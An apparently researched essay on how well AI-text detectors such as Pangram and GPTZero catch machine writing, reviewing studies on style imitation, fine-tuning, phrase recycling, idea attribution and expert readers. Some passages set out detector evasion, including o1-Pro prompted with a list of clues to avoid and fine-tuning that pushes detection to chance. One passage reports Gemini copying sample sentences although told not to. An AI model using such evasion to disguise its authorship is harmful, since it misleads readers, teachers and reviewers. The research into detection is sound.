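Epoch AI collected five passages of about 500 words from each of 99 authors, for a total of 495. A third of the authors wrote blogs or newsletters, a third wrote short fiction, and a third were scientists. All the passages predate ChatGPT.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same topic in response to a short, plain request. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly requested texts. Because the topics matched, topic can't explain why detectors treated the two groups differently. The researchers also removed titles and headings, in case the format revealed a text's origin.

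They used each detector's classification at its default setting. If AI had written the text, they counted a "mixed" classification from Pangram or GPTZero as a miss.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly requested AI texts missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Counting "mixed" as a detection would lower the share of imitations missed to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

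Imitation clearly helped the models' prose to pass, as the dull-writing claim predicts. But only one imitation in ten got past Pangram, and far more should have if a distinctive style were enough.

All three detectors are probably trained models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes GPTZero as a neural network, which fits its reported switch to a trained detector in 2023. Epoch AI says that GPTZero relies on perplexity and burstiness, but that seems to be out of date.

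### Why scientific imitations passed more often than stories

The detectors' misses were very uneven across genres. Each figure below is the share of 99 imitations that a detector missed:

| Imitations of | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction writers | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Bloggers | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Scientists | 25% | 24% | 29% |

If detectors caught only dull writing, we would expect the opposite order. Scientific papers use stock phrases, a narrow range of tones and a fixed sequence of topics, so detectors should easily catch imitations of them and wrongly flag many passages by human scientists. But Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 165 human scientific passages, and OriginalityAI flagged one. OriginalityAI's false positives were mostly in fiction, where it flagged 16 of 165 human passages.

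A better explanation is that convention makes human and machine writing more alike. Writers have only a few acceptable ways to report a measurement, so a person and a model will often choose the same one. In a short story, the writer has to invent the names, events, images and ending, and any of these choices can reveal a model's habits. Suppose that each revealing choice is 1.5 times as common in machine prose as in human prose, and that the choices are independent. Three of them multiply the odds that a machine wrote the passage by about 3, while ten multiply the odds by about 58.

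Convention can't be the whole explanation, because no detector missed more than one of the 99 scientific passages requested with a plain prompt. The assistant style from post-training evidently shows even in scientific prose. Five samples of a scientist's writing, unlike five samples of a novelist's, seem to have helped the models suppress enough of that style to pass a quarter of the time.

Pangram's hard negative mining may also contribute, because it could make the detector require stronger evidence to flag formal prose. Epoch AI reported only verdicts, not the underlying scores, so its results can't show whether scientific imitations resemble human papers or Pangram just has a higher threshold for flagging them. OriginalityAI, by contrast, may flag fiction too readily, whoever wrote it. That would not explain Pangram's success with fiction, where it missed one imitation and flagged no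 human passages.

Other tests also find that detectors rarely flag human scientific prose but often miss machine-written scientific prose. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used the same version of Pangram as Epoch AI. Pangram flagged 1 of 5,000 human abstracts but missed 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences, 33% in the life sciences, 31% in the physical sciences and 27% in the social sciences. The miss rate also depended strongly on which model rewrote the abstracts. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, GPTZero's accuracy on scientific abstracts was 60%, as low as Pangram's.

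Specialised detectors can catch much of the machine writing that general ones miss. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes detectors trained for mathematical writing, a highly conventional kind of prose. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, they caught roughly nine in ten AI-written passages, while simple classifiers caught at most 31% of proofs by leading models. Human and machine mathematical writing therefore differ, but the differences are hard to detect.

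Epoch AI's figures for individual models within a genre are much less certain than its totals, because each rests on only 33 texts. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations (48%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 67%. The imitated authors were also well known, so the models may have learned their styles in training, and imitations of an unknown student might be worse. Longer passages would give a detector more evidence. Nobody measured how dull the texts were, so the argument from genre depends on scientific prose being generally more formulaic than fiction.

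These results apply to the detectors as they were in June 2026, and Pangram and GPTZero have both released new versions since. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on texts from 24 public datasets. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English and caught about 97% of the fully AI-written ones. One co-author works for Pangram Labs. The study was not designed to test imitations of named authors, so it doesn't show whether the new version still misses a quarter of the scientific imitations.

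### How close the imitations came

Someone who thinks detectors only detect dull writing could reply that the fiction imitations were still dull. A model imitating a celebrated novelist may produce its usual prose with a few of the novelist's mannerisms added, and a detector of dull writing would correctly flag it.

There is good evidence that models imitate poorly. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) asked six models to write product reviews in the style of 100 Amazon reviewers, chosen because each wrote very consistently. They measured the results with a program that places texts by the same person closer together than texts by different people. On average, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart.

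Gemini 3 Pro's imitations were on average 0.30 away from the reviewer's own texts, Claude Opus 4.5's were 0.38 away, and those of the other four models were more than 0.43 away. So for five of the six models, the imitation was typically no closer to its target than another person's review was. Most models' reviews also formed their own clusters, apart from the human reviews. Alex Reinhart, a statistician who led an earlier study of model prose, similarly says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human or Is It AI?* that people adapt their writing to the situation, while language models tend to keep to their own style.

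Gemini did better partly by copying. About 700 sentences in its reviews exactly matched sentences in the samples, even when the instructions forbade copying. For comparison, Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact matches between two sets of reviews by the same people.

Copying might also explain why Gemini wrote 20 of the 30 imitations that Pangram missed in Epoch AI's test. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had copied sentences from the scientists' papers, Pangram would have been partly right to label the imitations human. But Epoch AI used a later version of Gemini and reported no check for copied sentences. OriginalityAI also missed more of GPT-5.5's scientific imitations (39%) than of Gemini's (27%), so copying is unlikely to explain all the misses.

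The reply is therefore somewhat persuasive for fiction, but it does not explain why the detectors missed so many scientific imitations or flagged almost none of the human scientists' writing.

### Models trained on an author's books

A fairer test of the dull-writing claim needs imitations that good readers find convincing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) produced some by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on authors' books, as described in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*.

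They recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. These writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same samples and instructions, then wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 separate copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper, give the experts' preferences as simple percentages, shown here beside the detection rates:

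| | Models given samples | Models fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who preferred the AI passage | 17% | 62% |
| AI passages flagged by Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| AI passages flagged by GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

The experts were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own passages. Another 516 college-educated readers liked the fine-tuned output even more. The researchers estimate that these readers chose it over the human passage 70% of the time for quality and 80% for likeness to the author's style.

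The detection rates after fine-tuning come from only 30 passages. Pangram flagged one of them, or 3%, and its true rate could be as high as 17%, but the fall from 97% is far too large to be chance. The first column shows that the detectors readily flagged the other imitations, so the low rates after fine-tuning are not due to a general failure to flag fiction.

Of all the results in these experiments, this one best fits the claim that detectors detect only dull writing. Professional writers judged the prose better after fine-tuning, and the detectors stopped flagging it. Clichés were part of the reason. Before fine-tuning, these experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most like AI, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that link. After fine-tuning, it accounted for almost none. But clichés and two other measured features together explained only a quarter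 of the original link, so Pangram and the experts must have been reacting mainly to other things.

The result has another possible explanation. Fine-tuning on novels also overwrites the assistant's style, and a detector trained to recognise that style would miss the text whether the new style was distinctive or bland. All 50 authors were distinctive, so this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

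### Real classics that look more like AI than their imitations

Detectors that rely on fixed statistics can do worse than guessing when a model imitates a named author. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, further trained three base models on books by seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They ran seven such detectors on real passages and on the models' continuations of the same openings. The average AUROC was between 0.32 and 0.49, depending on the model, where guessing would score 0.5. On a general benchmark of older models, the same detectors had averaged between 0.68 and 0.87.

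The detector that measures the average probability of the words did especially badly on imitations by Qwen3-4B. Its AUROC was 0.09, which means that in 91% of random pairs it rated the real passage as more like AI than the imitation. The dull-writing claim is true of this kind of detector, which flags predictable prose, and here the human prose was more predictable. Memorisation may be one reason, as with the US Constitution.

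An AUROC of 0.09 means that the detector could tell the real passages from the imitations but usually ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its verdicts would give an AUROC of 0.91, but it is hard to know when to reverse them, because the same detector gave the right order for most of the models in the general benchmark. Imitations of bloggers by models that had only seen samples caused less trouble on average, except when GPT-4o wrote them.

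### Models trained on ordinary tweets

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, provide the comparison that the experiment with novelists lacks. They fine-tuned four models on ordinary tweets about random topics, which pushed the models' prose towards the typical tweet rather than anyone's distinctive voice. The models then wrote posts about 11 controversial subjects, such as Brexit and climate change. The researchers compared these posts with 11,000 human tweets from before March 2022.

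Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o used far more emojis than people do and wrote longer posts with more contractions. Afterwards these differences nearly disappeared. The accuracy of detection fell with them:

| Who judged the posts | GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| A detector trained on that model's own posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Half the posts in the detector tests were human, so GPTZero did no better than chance. The fine-tuned model's posts were harder to detect because they had lost the features that mark an assistant's writing. They had also moved closer to the average tweet, which should not have made them harder to detect if GPTZero detected only dull writing. The same explanation fits the results for the novelists.

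The other detector's result shows that some signal remained. An accuracy of 71.6% on an even mix of human and AI posts implies a total variation distance of at least 0.43, which is considerable for text as short as a tweet. An investigator with several posts from one account could do better. If the detector's mistakes were independent and equally common for both kinds of post, a majority vote over 11 posts would be right about 94% of the time.

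That detector was trained on posts by the same model it was trying to catch, which few investigators would be able to do. Dawkins and colleagues therefore also trained detectors on related models. A detector trained on ordinary GPT-4o identified the fine-tuned version's posts with 50.5% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. Another, trained on a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on fewer tweets, reached 69.4%. The researchers conclude that related models are a poor substitute for the real one, and the loss was larger for a small version of Llama, where accuracy fell from 86% to 78%. But for GPT-4o, the fine-tuned copy worked nearly as well as the real model, so detector companies might recover much of the remaining signal by fine-tuning their own models and training detectors on the output.

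## Measuring originality directly: recycled phrases, and who had the ideas

Genre and fame are only rough guides to a text's originality, so several research teams have measured it directly. They found that language models often reuse more existing phrases than accomplished human writers do, so recycled phrasing is some evidence that a machine wrote the text. The source of the ideas affects the verdict much less than the wording does. Pangram rarely flags a story that a person wrote in their own words, even when a language model supplied the plot.

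### How much of a text already exists on the web

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, introduced the Creativity Index, which measures how much of a text someone could piece together from strings of words already on the web. For a minimum string length L, they find every string of L or more words that the text shares with a large reference collection. The words outside those strings are the text's unique words at that length. The index adds up their share of the text over a range of lengths:

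Creativity Index = Σ (share of words that belong to no shared string of L or more words), summed over L.

Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one eight-word string that appears on the web, and no other shared string of five words or more. When L is 5 to 8, 12 of the 20 words are unique, a share of 0.6. When L is 9 to 12, every word is unique, a share of 1. Adding the shares for all eight values of L gives an index of 6.4, compared with 8 for a sentence with no shared strings.

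The reference collection, RedPajama, contains about 900 million web documents. Lu and colleagues took human texts from published books, popular modern poems and famous speeches. Five language models, including ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat, were given an opening sentence and wrote texts of the same kinds. Human texts scored 52% higher on the index for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches, an average of 66%. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" made no significant difference. When the researchers also counted strings with a similar meaning but different words, the gap for novels grew from 52% to 103%.

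The index also works as a detector if a low value counts as a sign of machine writing. Its AUROC was 30% higher than that of DetectGPT, a 2023 detector based on word probabilities. It also beat Ghostbuster, which was trained on ChatGPT's output, in five of six kinds of text. The tests included news articles and mathematical proofs as well as creative writing. This is the strongest sign that low originality and machine origin go together, because the index only checks whether someone has used the phrases before and uses no information about how models write.

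But the gap depends on which human writers the models are compared with. Lu and colleagues deliberately chose good writers, and they acknowledge that some human writing is "mediocre, tedious and unoriginal". Professional authors also differ a great deal from one another. The index for *The Hunger Games* was 35% higher than for *Twilight*, a slightly larger gap than the one between human and machine poems.

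Self-published novels on Amazon show the same problem more clearly. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, looked for rare expressions from existing books. They counted an expression as rare if it appeared in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026), published by the institute whose search engine the team used, gives the average share of the text that such expressions covered:

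| Books | Share covered by rare expressions from existing books |
|---|---|
| 200 top-selling novels with more than 25% AI text | 41.6% |
| 200 top-selling novels with no detected AI text | 37.2% |
| Award-winning or nominated literature | 19.1% |

The gap between the two groups of bestsellers is 4.4 percentage points, while the gap between human bestsellers and prize-listed literature is about 18. A program that measured only this kind of recycling would be much better at telling genre fiction from literary fiction than at telling machines from people. The 4.4 points may also be an overestimate, because the researchers used an AI detector to sort the books. If that detector responds to recycled phrases, it would have put the more derivative books in the AI group.

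### Why a newer comparison points the other way

In the comparison of word strings by Anand and colleagues, human texts were the most recycled and post-trained models' texts the least.

Copies of the human texts in the reference collection probably explain much of this disagreement. A text that matches itself would have a Creativity Index of zero, so Lu and colleagues removed such copies. They dropped any document that contained at least 90% of the human text's words in the same order, used Llama 2 Chat to check those that contained between 30% and 90%, and excluded documents that cited the text. The collection that Anand and colleagues used still included the sources of many of their human texts, and the differences were largest in the genres with the most overlap.

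A moderate number of copies would be enough to reverse the order. For news articles, shared strings covered 55% of the human text, compared with 25% for base models and 12% for post-trained ones. If the collection contained half of the human articles in full, and shared strings covered only 10% of the others, the human average would still be 55%, even though the articles without copies were less recycled than either kind of machine text. The real number of copies may be quite different. To find out whether human writing was still the most recycled, someone would have to remove the copies and repeat the measurement.

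The studies also disagree about post-training, and copies of the human texts can't directly explain that. Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training, lowered the Creativity Index by 30% on average, so post-trained models recycled more than base models, whereas the newer study found that they recycled less. One possible reason is that Lu and colleagues tested different, older models, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. Memorisation may also have played a part. A base model that had memorised one of the texts in the newer study might have recited the rest when given the opening, which an assistant following an instruction would be less likely to do.

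When Lu and colleagues counted near matches as well as exact ones, the effect of post-training shrank from 30% to 9%. That suggests post-training changed the models' wording more than what they said, which fits the researchers' guess that the models had settled on a style that human raters liked.

### Phrases that models share with one another

A collection of old human writing can't reveal phrases that only newer models overuse. Lu and colleagues faced this problem with GPT-4, whose training data was about two years newer than RedPajama. They built a different reference collection by having three other companies' models (Gemma, Llama 3 and Mixtral) continue 150,000 sentences from the web. The human novels had an index 30% higher than GPT-4's when measured against this machine-written text. GPT-4 therefore shared more phrases with other companies' models than the novelists did.

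This kind of sameness is a property of a collection, so a reader with only one text may be unable to see it. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that "notably" was 27 times as frequent in text that a model had edited as in human text. "Consequently" was 21 times as frequent and "additionally" 6 times. These are all ordinary words. But suppose people use "notably" once in 10,000 words. A 500-word human passage would then have about a 5% chance of containing it, and an edited passage about a 74% chance. Finding the word in a passage would therefore multiply the odds that a model had edited it by roughly 15.

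The shared feature doesn't have to be dull, either. Rajendhran and colleagues mention "Mara" as a character name typical of AI fiction. If human authors used the name in one story in 1,000 and a model used it in one in 20, it would be 50 times as common in the model's stories. Yet "Mara" is a less predictable choice than "Sarah", so a detector that measured perplexity might count it as a small sign of human writing. A detector trained on thousands of machine stories can learn to count it as a sign of machine writing instead.

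Writing can repeat plots and arguments as well as words. Desai and colleagues cite several recent studies that found growing sameness in AI writing, including one in which different models' stories converged on similar narrative choices. The sameness is only partial, since strong language models can often name the company whose model wrote a text. But it helps explain how detectors can recognise fluent prose in which no single sentence looks suspicious, because they can learn patterns that only show up across many texts.

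### Separating the ideas from the words

In August 2026 Pangram labelled an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* as 100% AI-generated. Its author, the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, replied, "Of course I used AI." Paul Gigot, who edits the newspaper's opinion pages, defended the article, saying that the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Pangram's label applied to the prose and could not show who had thought of the argument.

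Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) use this case to introduce IdeaLens, a detector for ideas. They define a document's ideas as what its author decided to say, including its claims, events and organisation. A language model reduces each document to an outline, giving every item a role, such as "evaluation", and a short description of its content. For training, another model rewords the outline to remove traces of the original phrasing. They trained IdeaLens on about 842,000 such outlines of web documents, each with the label Pangram gave the full text.

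Those labels describe who wrote the words. The researchers assumed that the same person or model had usually supplied the ideas, and excluded documents that Pangram labeled mixed. As a control, they trained a second detector, ProseLens, on the full text of the same documents, with the same labels. Any difference between the two detectors must therefore come from using outlines instead of full text.

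IdeaLens somewhat supports the view that machine ideas are duller. The details it treats as signs of AI could often apply to almost anything. An AI review of a speaker praises its "premium audio fidelity", while a human review of a camera notes that the battery hatch is inaccessible when the camera is on a tripod. IdeaLens also associates AI with claims that go beyond the evidence and with reviews that mention no drawbacks. Formulaic structure matters much less. The AUROC was 0.993 with shuffled outlines, the same as without the role labels, but only 0.601 with the roles alone.

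Detectors like Pangram could in principle use such clues too. To find out, the researchers needed texts whose ideas and words came from different sources. There are four possible combinations:

| | Human words | AI words |
|---|---|---|
| **Human ideas** | Ordinary human writing | A model writes up or polishes a person's ideas |
| **AI ideas** | A person writes up a model's ideas | Ordinary AI writing |

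Rajendhran and colleagues tested how detectors treat human ideas in AI words by having GPT-5.6 models write documents from increasingly detailed human plans. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the prompt gave only the topic, but 7% when it gave a full outline of a human document. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines. IdeaLens's rate fell most when the prompts began to include content as well as structure. When the plans came from AI documents, IdeaLens flagged more than 96% at every level of detail, so longer prompts alone don't explain the drop.

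For AI ideas in human words, they created a dataset called TwiceTold. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 stories of about 500 words, and the researchers reduced each to an outline. Seventeen computer science students and faculty members then wrote new stories from the outlines, in person, without seeing the originals. The table shows the share of stories that each detector flagged:

| | Pangram 4 | ProseLens | IdeaLens |
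|---|---|---|---|
| The model's original stories | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| The people's versions | 8% | 0% | 68% |

The originals and the human versions follow the same outlines, so their plots can't explain why Pangram flagged every original but only four of the human versions. The researchers suspect that it flagged those four because of names such as Mara, which the writers had taken from the outlines.

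The writers did not follow the plans exactly. IdeaLens missed 16 of the human versions, 12 of which contained fantasy or other speculative elements. The 16 generally included new events or details about the imagined world. Given the full stories instead of outlines, IdeaLens flagged only 6%, perhaps because the full text contained more of the writers' own inventions. So some of Pangram's "human" verdicts may reflect added human ideas as well as human wording.

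### Judging the same text twice

Desai and colleagues asked general-purpose language models to estimate how much of each text's prose and how many of its ideas came from AI. The models received one document at a time, with no web access or examples. The researchers ran all their models on a sample of 860 documents, including the 50 TwiceTold stories. The table gives the share of correct labels, and the averages count each of the four combinations of ideas and words equally.

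| | TwiceTold: words | TwiceTold: ideas | Average: words | Average: ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96% | – | 97.5% (three combinations) | – |
| IdeaLens | – | 68% | – | 86.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 98% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 64% | 93.3% | 87.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 72% | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% | 62% | 93.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 30% | 93.3% | 79.5% |

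Pangram 4.1 correctly labelled the prose of 48 of the 50 TwiceTold stories as human, although their plots came from AI. If it had been detecting unoriginal ideas, it should have flagged many of them. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the words of all 50 stories to people and the ideas of 49 to AI, so the stories did contain signs of where their plots came from, but Pangram's verdicts did not depend much on those signs.

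For example, Fable attributed the ideas in one story, about a lantern and a firefly, to AI because of their "stock choices" and the moral stated at the end. It attributed the prose to a person because of slips such as "mistook greatness with size", which a model would be unlikely to make.

Mistakes like that may also have made the test easier. The writers were not professional authors, and a careful novelist who worked from a machine's outline might leave fewer clues. With only fifty stories tested, Pangram's true accuracy on stories like these could be as low as about 86%. The experiment shows that who supplied a plot has little effect on Pangram's verdicts, but nobody rated the plots for originality, so it doesn't show how Pangram treats the dullest ones.

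A larger test supports the general-purpose models' scores. On 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon labelled 94% to 95% of the words and 89% to 90% of the ideas correctly, again with each combination counted equally. IdeaLens reached 87% on ideas. Desai and colleagues did not run Fable on the full collection because of the cost. The larger test adds no evidence about texts with human words and AI ideas, though, because TwiceTold was the only source of such texts.

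Both research teams have ties to Pangram Labs. Bradley Emi of Pangram co-wrote the study by Desai and colleagues, and the company gave both projects free credits. Jenna Russell, who worked on both, also co-wrote the technical report on Pangram 4. IdeaLens was trained on Pangram's labels, so it may have inherited some of Pangram's mistakes. The results are not especially flattering to Pangram, since Desai and colleagues conclude that ordinary language models now match it. The TwiceTold stories are public, so an independent team could repeat the test cheaply. A larger set of stories by more experienced writers would be even more useful.

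### What counts as AI-written after a model has edited it

The table has no score for Pangram on human ideas in AI words because Pangram defines "AI-written" differently from Desai and colleagues. They count a person's prose as AI-written if it has passed through a language model at all. In one benchmark, the lightest edit changes a median of 2% of the words, or about 10 words in a 500-word essay. Pangram applies a label such as "AI-assisted" only when it estimates that a model has changed the text by more than a certain amount.

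Pangram began to measure editing this way with version 3.0, and *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind it. Pangram explains that its researchers had three language models edit human texts using 303 prompts, then measured how much each edited version differed from the original, on a scale from 0 for an unedited human text to 1 for a fully AI-generated one. They then trained the detector to predict the score from the edited version alone, because a teacher would not normally have the original draft.

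This approach suits text in which the human and machine contributions can't be labeled separately, as they could be if a person wrote one paragraph and a model wrote the next. When a model rewords a person's whole review, the meaning may be the person's while most of the words are the model's. Pangram's example is a human paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro. After ChatGPT cleaned it up for submission to a journal, Pangram scored it 0.52 and labeled it "lightly edited". When ChatGPT was asked for more vibrant language, the score was 0.79, or "moderately edited". When ChatGPT rewrote the paragraph in Ishiguro's style, it scored 0.89 and Pangram labeled it fully AI.

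A single score still hides some differences. *MixDetect* (2026) separately measures how much of a text a model has edited and how strongly it has edited those parts, then multiplies the two. An essay scores 0.2 if a model lightly rephrases half of it, with a strength of 0.4, or completely rewrites one fifth of it. A teacher might forgive the light rephrasing but object to the complete rewrite.

The same polished essay can therefore get several labels, each correct by its own definition:

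| Label | A model corrects a few words of a human essay | A model rewrites the whole essay but keeps its content |
|---|---|---|
| Words, as Desai and colleagues define them | AI | AI |
| Ideas, as Desai and colleagues define them | Human | Human |
| Pangram's published categories | Human or lightly AI-assisted | Moderately AI-assisted or fully AI |

Benchmark makers and detector companies have practical reasons for their choices. Benchmark makers know how they produced each text, so they can easily record whether a model was involved. A detector has only the finished text, in which a change of ten words may be undetectable. Companies also have to serve customers who permit spelling correction but not ghostwriting. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), which introduces the AITDNA benchmark, criticizes researchers for often choosing their own criteria, sometimes without stating them, and says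 these criteria may have little to do with real needs. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes four classes that record who created a text and who edited it.

Even a single company can change its boundaries between categories. Pangram said that, from version 3.1, a text needed more AI help to count as "lightly AI-assisted". In version 3.3, Pangram (2026) rescaled the scores so that 0.75 or higher means "AI", though the Ishiguro paragraph's 0.79 had meant only "moderately edited" on the old scale. Translation is also hard to classify. Pangram's definitions for version 3.1 list it as light assistance, but a scientist who wrote five peer reviews in Chinese and translated them with a GPT model reported that version 3.0 rated two as heavily edited, two as moderately edited and one as lightly edited.

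Different kinds of detector also respond differently to rewriting. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark on which Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% to 94% of text written directly by a model, but only 15% to 31% of human text rewritten by a model. A rewritten text may keep the person's unusual facts and examples, which would make its words harder to predict. By contrast, Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 94% of the human essays in another dataset after a model rewrote them with the same content.

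In the same dataset, Pangram 4 flagged 55% of human essays in which a model had made only minor corrections. Those flags are false positives if a school allows grammar tools, but if it bans all use of AI, they are correct and the detector missed the other 45%.

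## Expert readers and language models that identify who wrote a text

Commercial detectors identify chatbots' ordinary prose well enough to rule out, for that prose, the strongest version of the impossibility claim, which is that a text contains no usable trace of who or what wrote it. But these detectors had to learn from large collections of labelled human and AI texts. People who work with language models every day can identify machine writing without that training. The newest general-purpose language models can do it from a simple prompt, and they can sometimes name the person who wrote a human text.

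### Readers who write with language models

Most people are poor judges of machine prose. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers gave machine-written and human-written news almost identical scores when asked about its source. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

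Such results could mean that there is nothing to notice, or that most readers don't know what to look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They took 150 articles from eight American publications, including the Associated Press and *Scientific American*. For each one, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length with the same title and subtitle. Readers judged the articles in random order, in batches of 60, and explained each verdict in a paragraph, without being told which of their answers were right.

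Four of the first five readers either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and 52% of the human ones, but rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The fifth edited AI text every day and made almost no mistakes, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar experience. The majority verdict of these five experts was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, an AI article that they took for human. That was their only mistake in the later batches, so their success wasn't just the result of the researchers picking people who happened to do well on the first one.

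The table shows the share of AI articles that the experts and three detectors caught in each batch:

| AI articles by | Expert majority | Pangram | GPTZero | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| o1-Pro | 97% | 100% | 77% | 73% |
| o1-Pro, told which signs to avoid | 100% | 90% | 47% | 7% |

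For the last batch, the researchers gave OpenAI's o1-Pro a guide compiled from the experts' lists of clues. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text's words are, caught only 2 of the 30 AI articles. The experts caught all 30, so the articles still contained signs of machine authorship that Binoculars missed.

The experts' explanations partly support the dull-writing claim. About 53% mentioned vocabulary, 36% sentence structure, 25% grammar and punctuation, and 24% originality. Experts complained of formulaic sentences and "safe" writing without surprises or humour. But other clues had little to do with dullness. Experts noticed that journalists repeat "says" while models prefer synonyms such as "notes" and "explains", so in this case the human habit is duller. One expert also paid attention to names, and about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude mentioned an Emily or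 a Sarah.

The inexperienced readers relied more on dullness. They took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which caused many of their false positives. They also distrusted "fancy" words in general, while the experts knew which words models overuse.

Readers can correct such assumptions with practice. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages, one written by a person and one by GPT-4o. Participants who learned the answer after each pair became more accurate. Those who learned the answers only at the end made the most mistakes when they felt most confident.

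A single expert is much less reliable than a majority vote of five. One of Russell and colleagues' experts treated slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and caught only 5 of o1-Pro's 30 ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. Another mistook 12% of the human articles for machine writing. Voting removes many such mistakes if the experts rely on different clues, as these five did. If each of five readers were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, their majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time.

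### Which company's model wrote it

If machine prose differed from human prose only by being duller, one company's prose should be hard to tell from another's. Desai and colleagues tested this with 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. Five language models each read one text at a time and named the model they thought had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. The table shows how often they named the right company:

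| Model making the guess | Texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Texts from the other eight companies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% |

Despite these high percentages, Fable was right only 51% of the time when it named Anthropic and 39% of the time when it named OpenAI, because it also gave these names to many texts from smaller companies, which had produced most of the collection. For example, it recognised 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but it recognised none by the later Kimi K3 and attributed nearly all of them to Claude. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training models on Claude's output, which could explain the resemblance.

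The models' explanations described different kinds of prose, not different amounts of dullness. They associated OpenAI's models with hedged claims and aphorisms, Anthropic's with dry wit and quiet endings, and Google's with piled-up adjectives and stock clichés. Some clues were typographical, such as Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks. Pasting the text into another program could easily remove such clues.

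An earlier experiment suggests that the signal doesn't depend on typography. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots. It picked the right chatbot for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers shuffled the words of each answer, which destroys sentence structure and makes perplexity meaningless. It also stayed above 90% after another model had reworded or translated the answers. The classifier must therefore have been able to use both word choice and content.

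A single scale from dull to original could hardly produce such results. Suppose every text has a dullness score, and each company's scores form a bell curve of the same width. Sorting three companies' texts with 98% accuracy from that score alone would require neighbouring companies' averages to be more than four standard deviations apart. One company's stories, news articles and opinion pieces would all have to fall within a narrow range that almost never overlapped with the next company's. For the five chatbots, the dullest and liveliest averages would have to be about 17 standard deviations apart.

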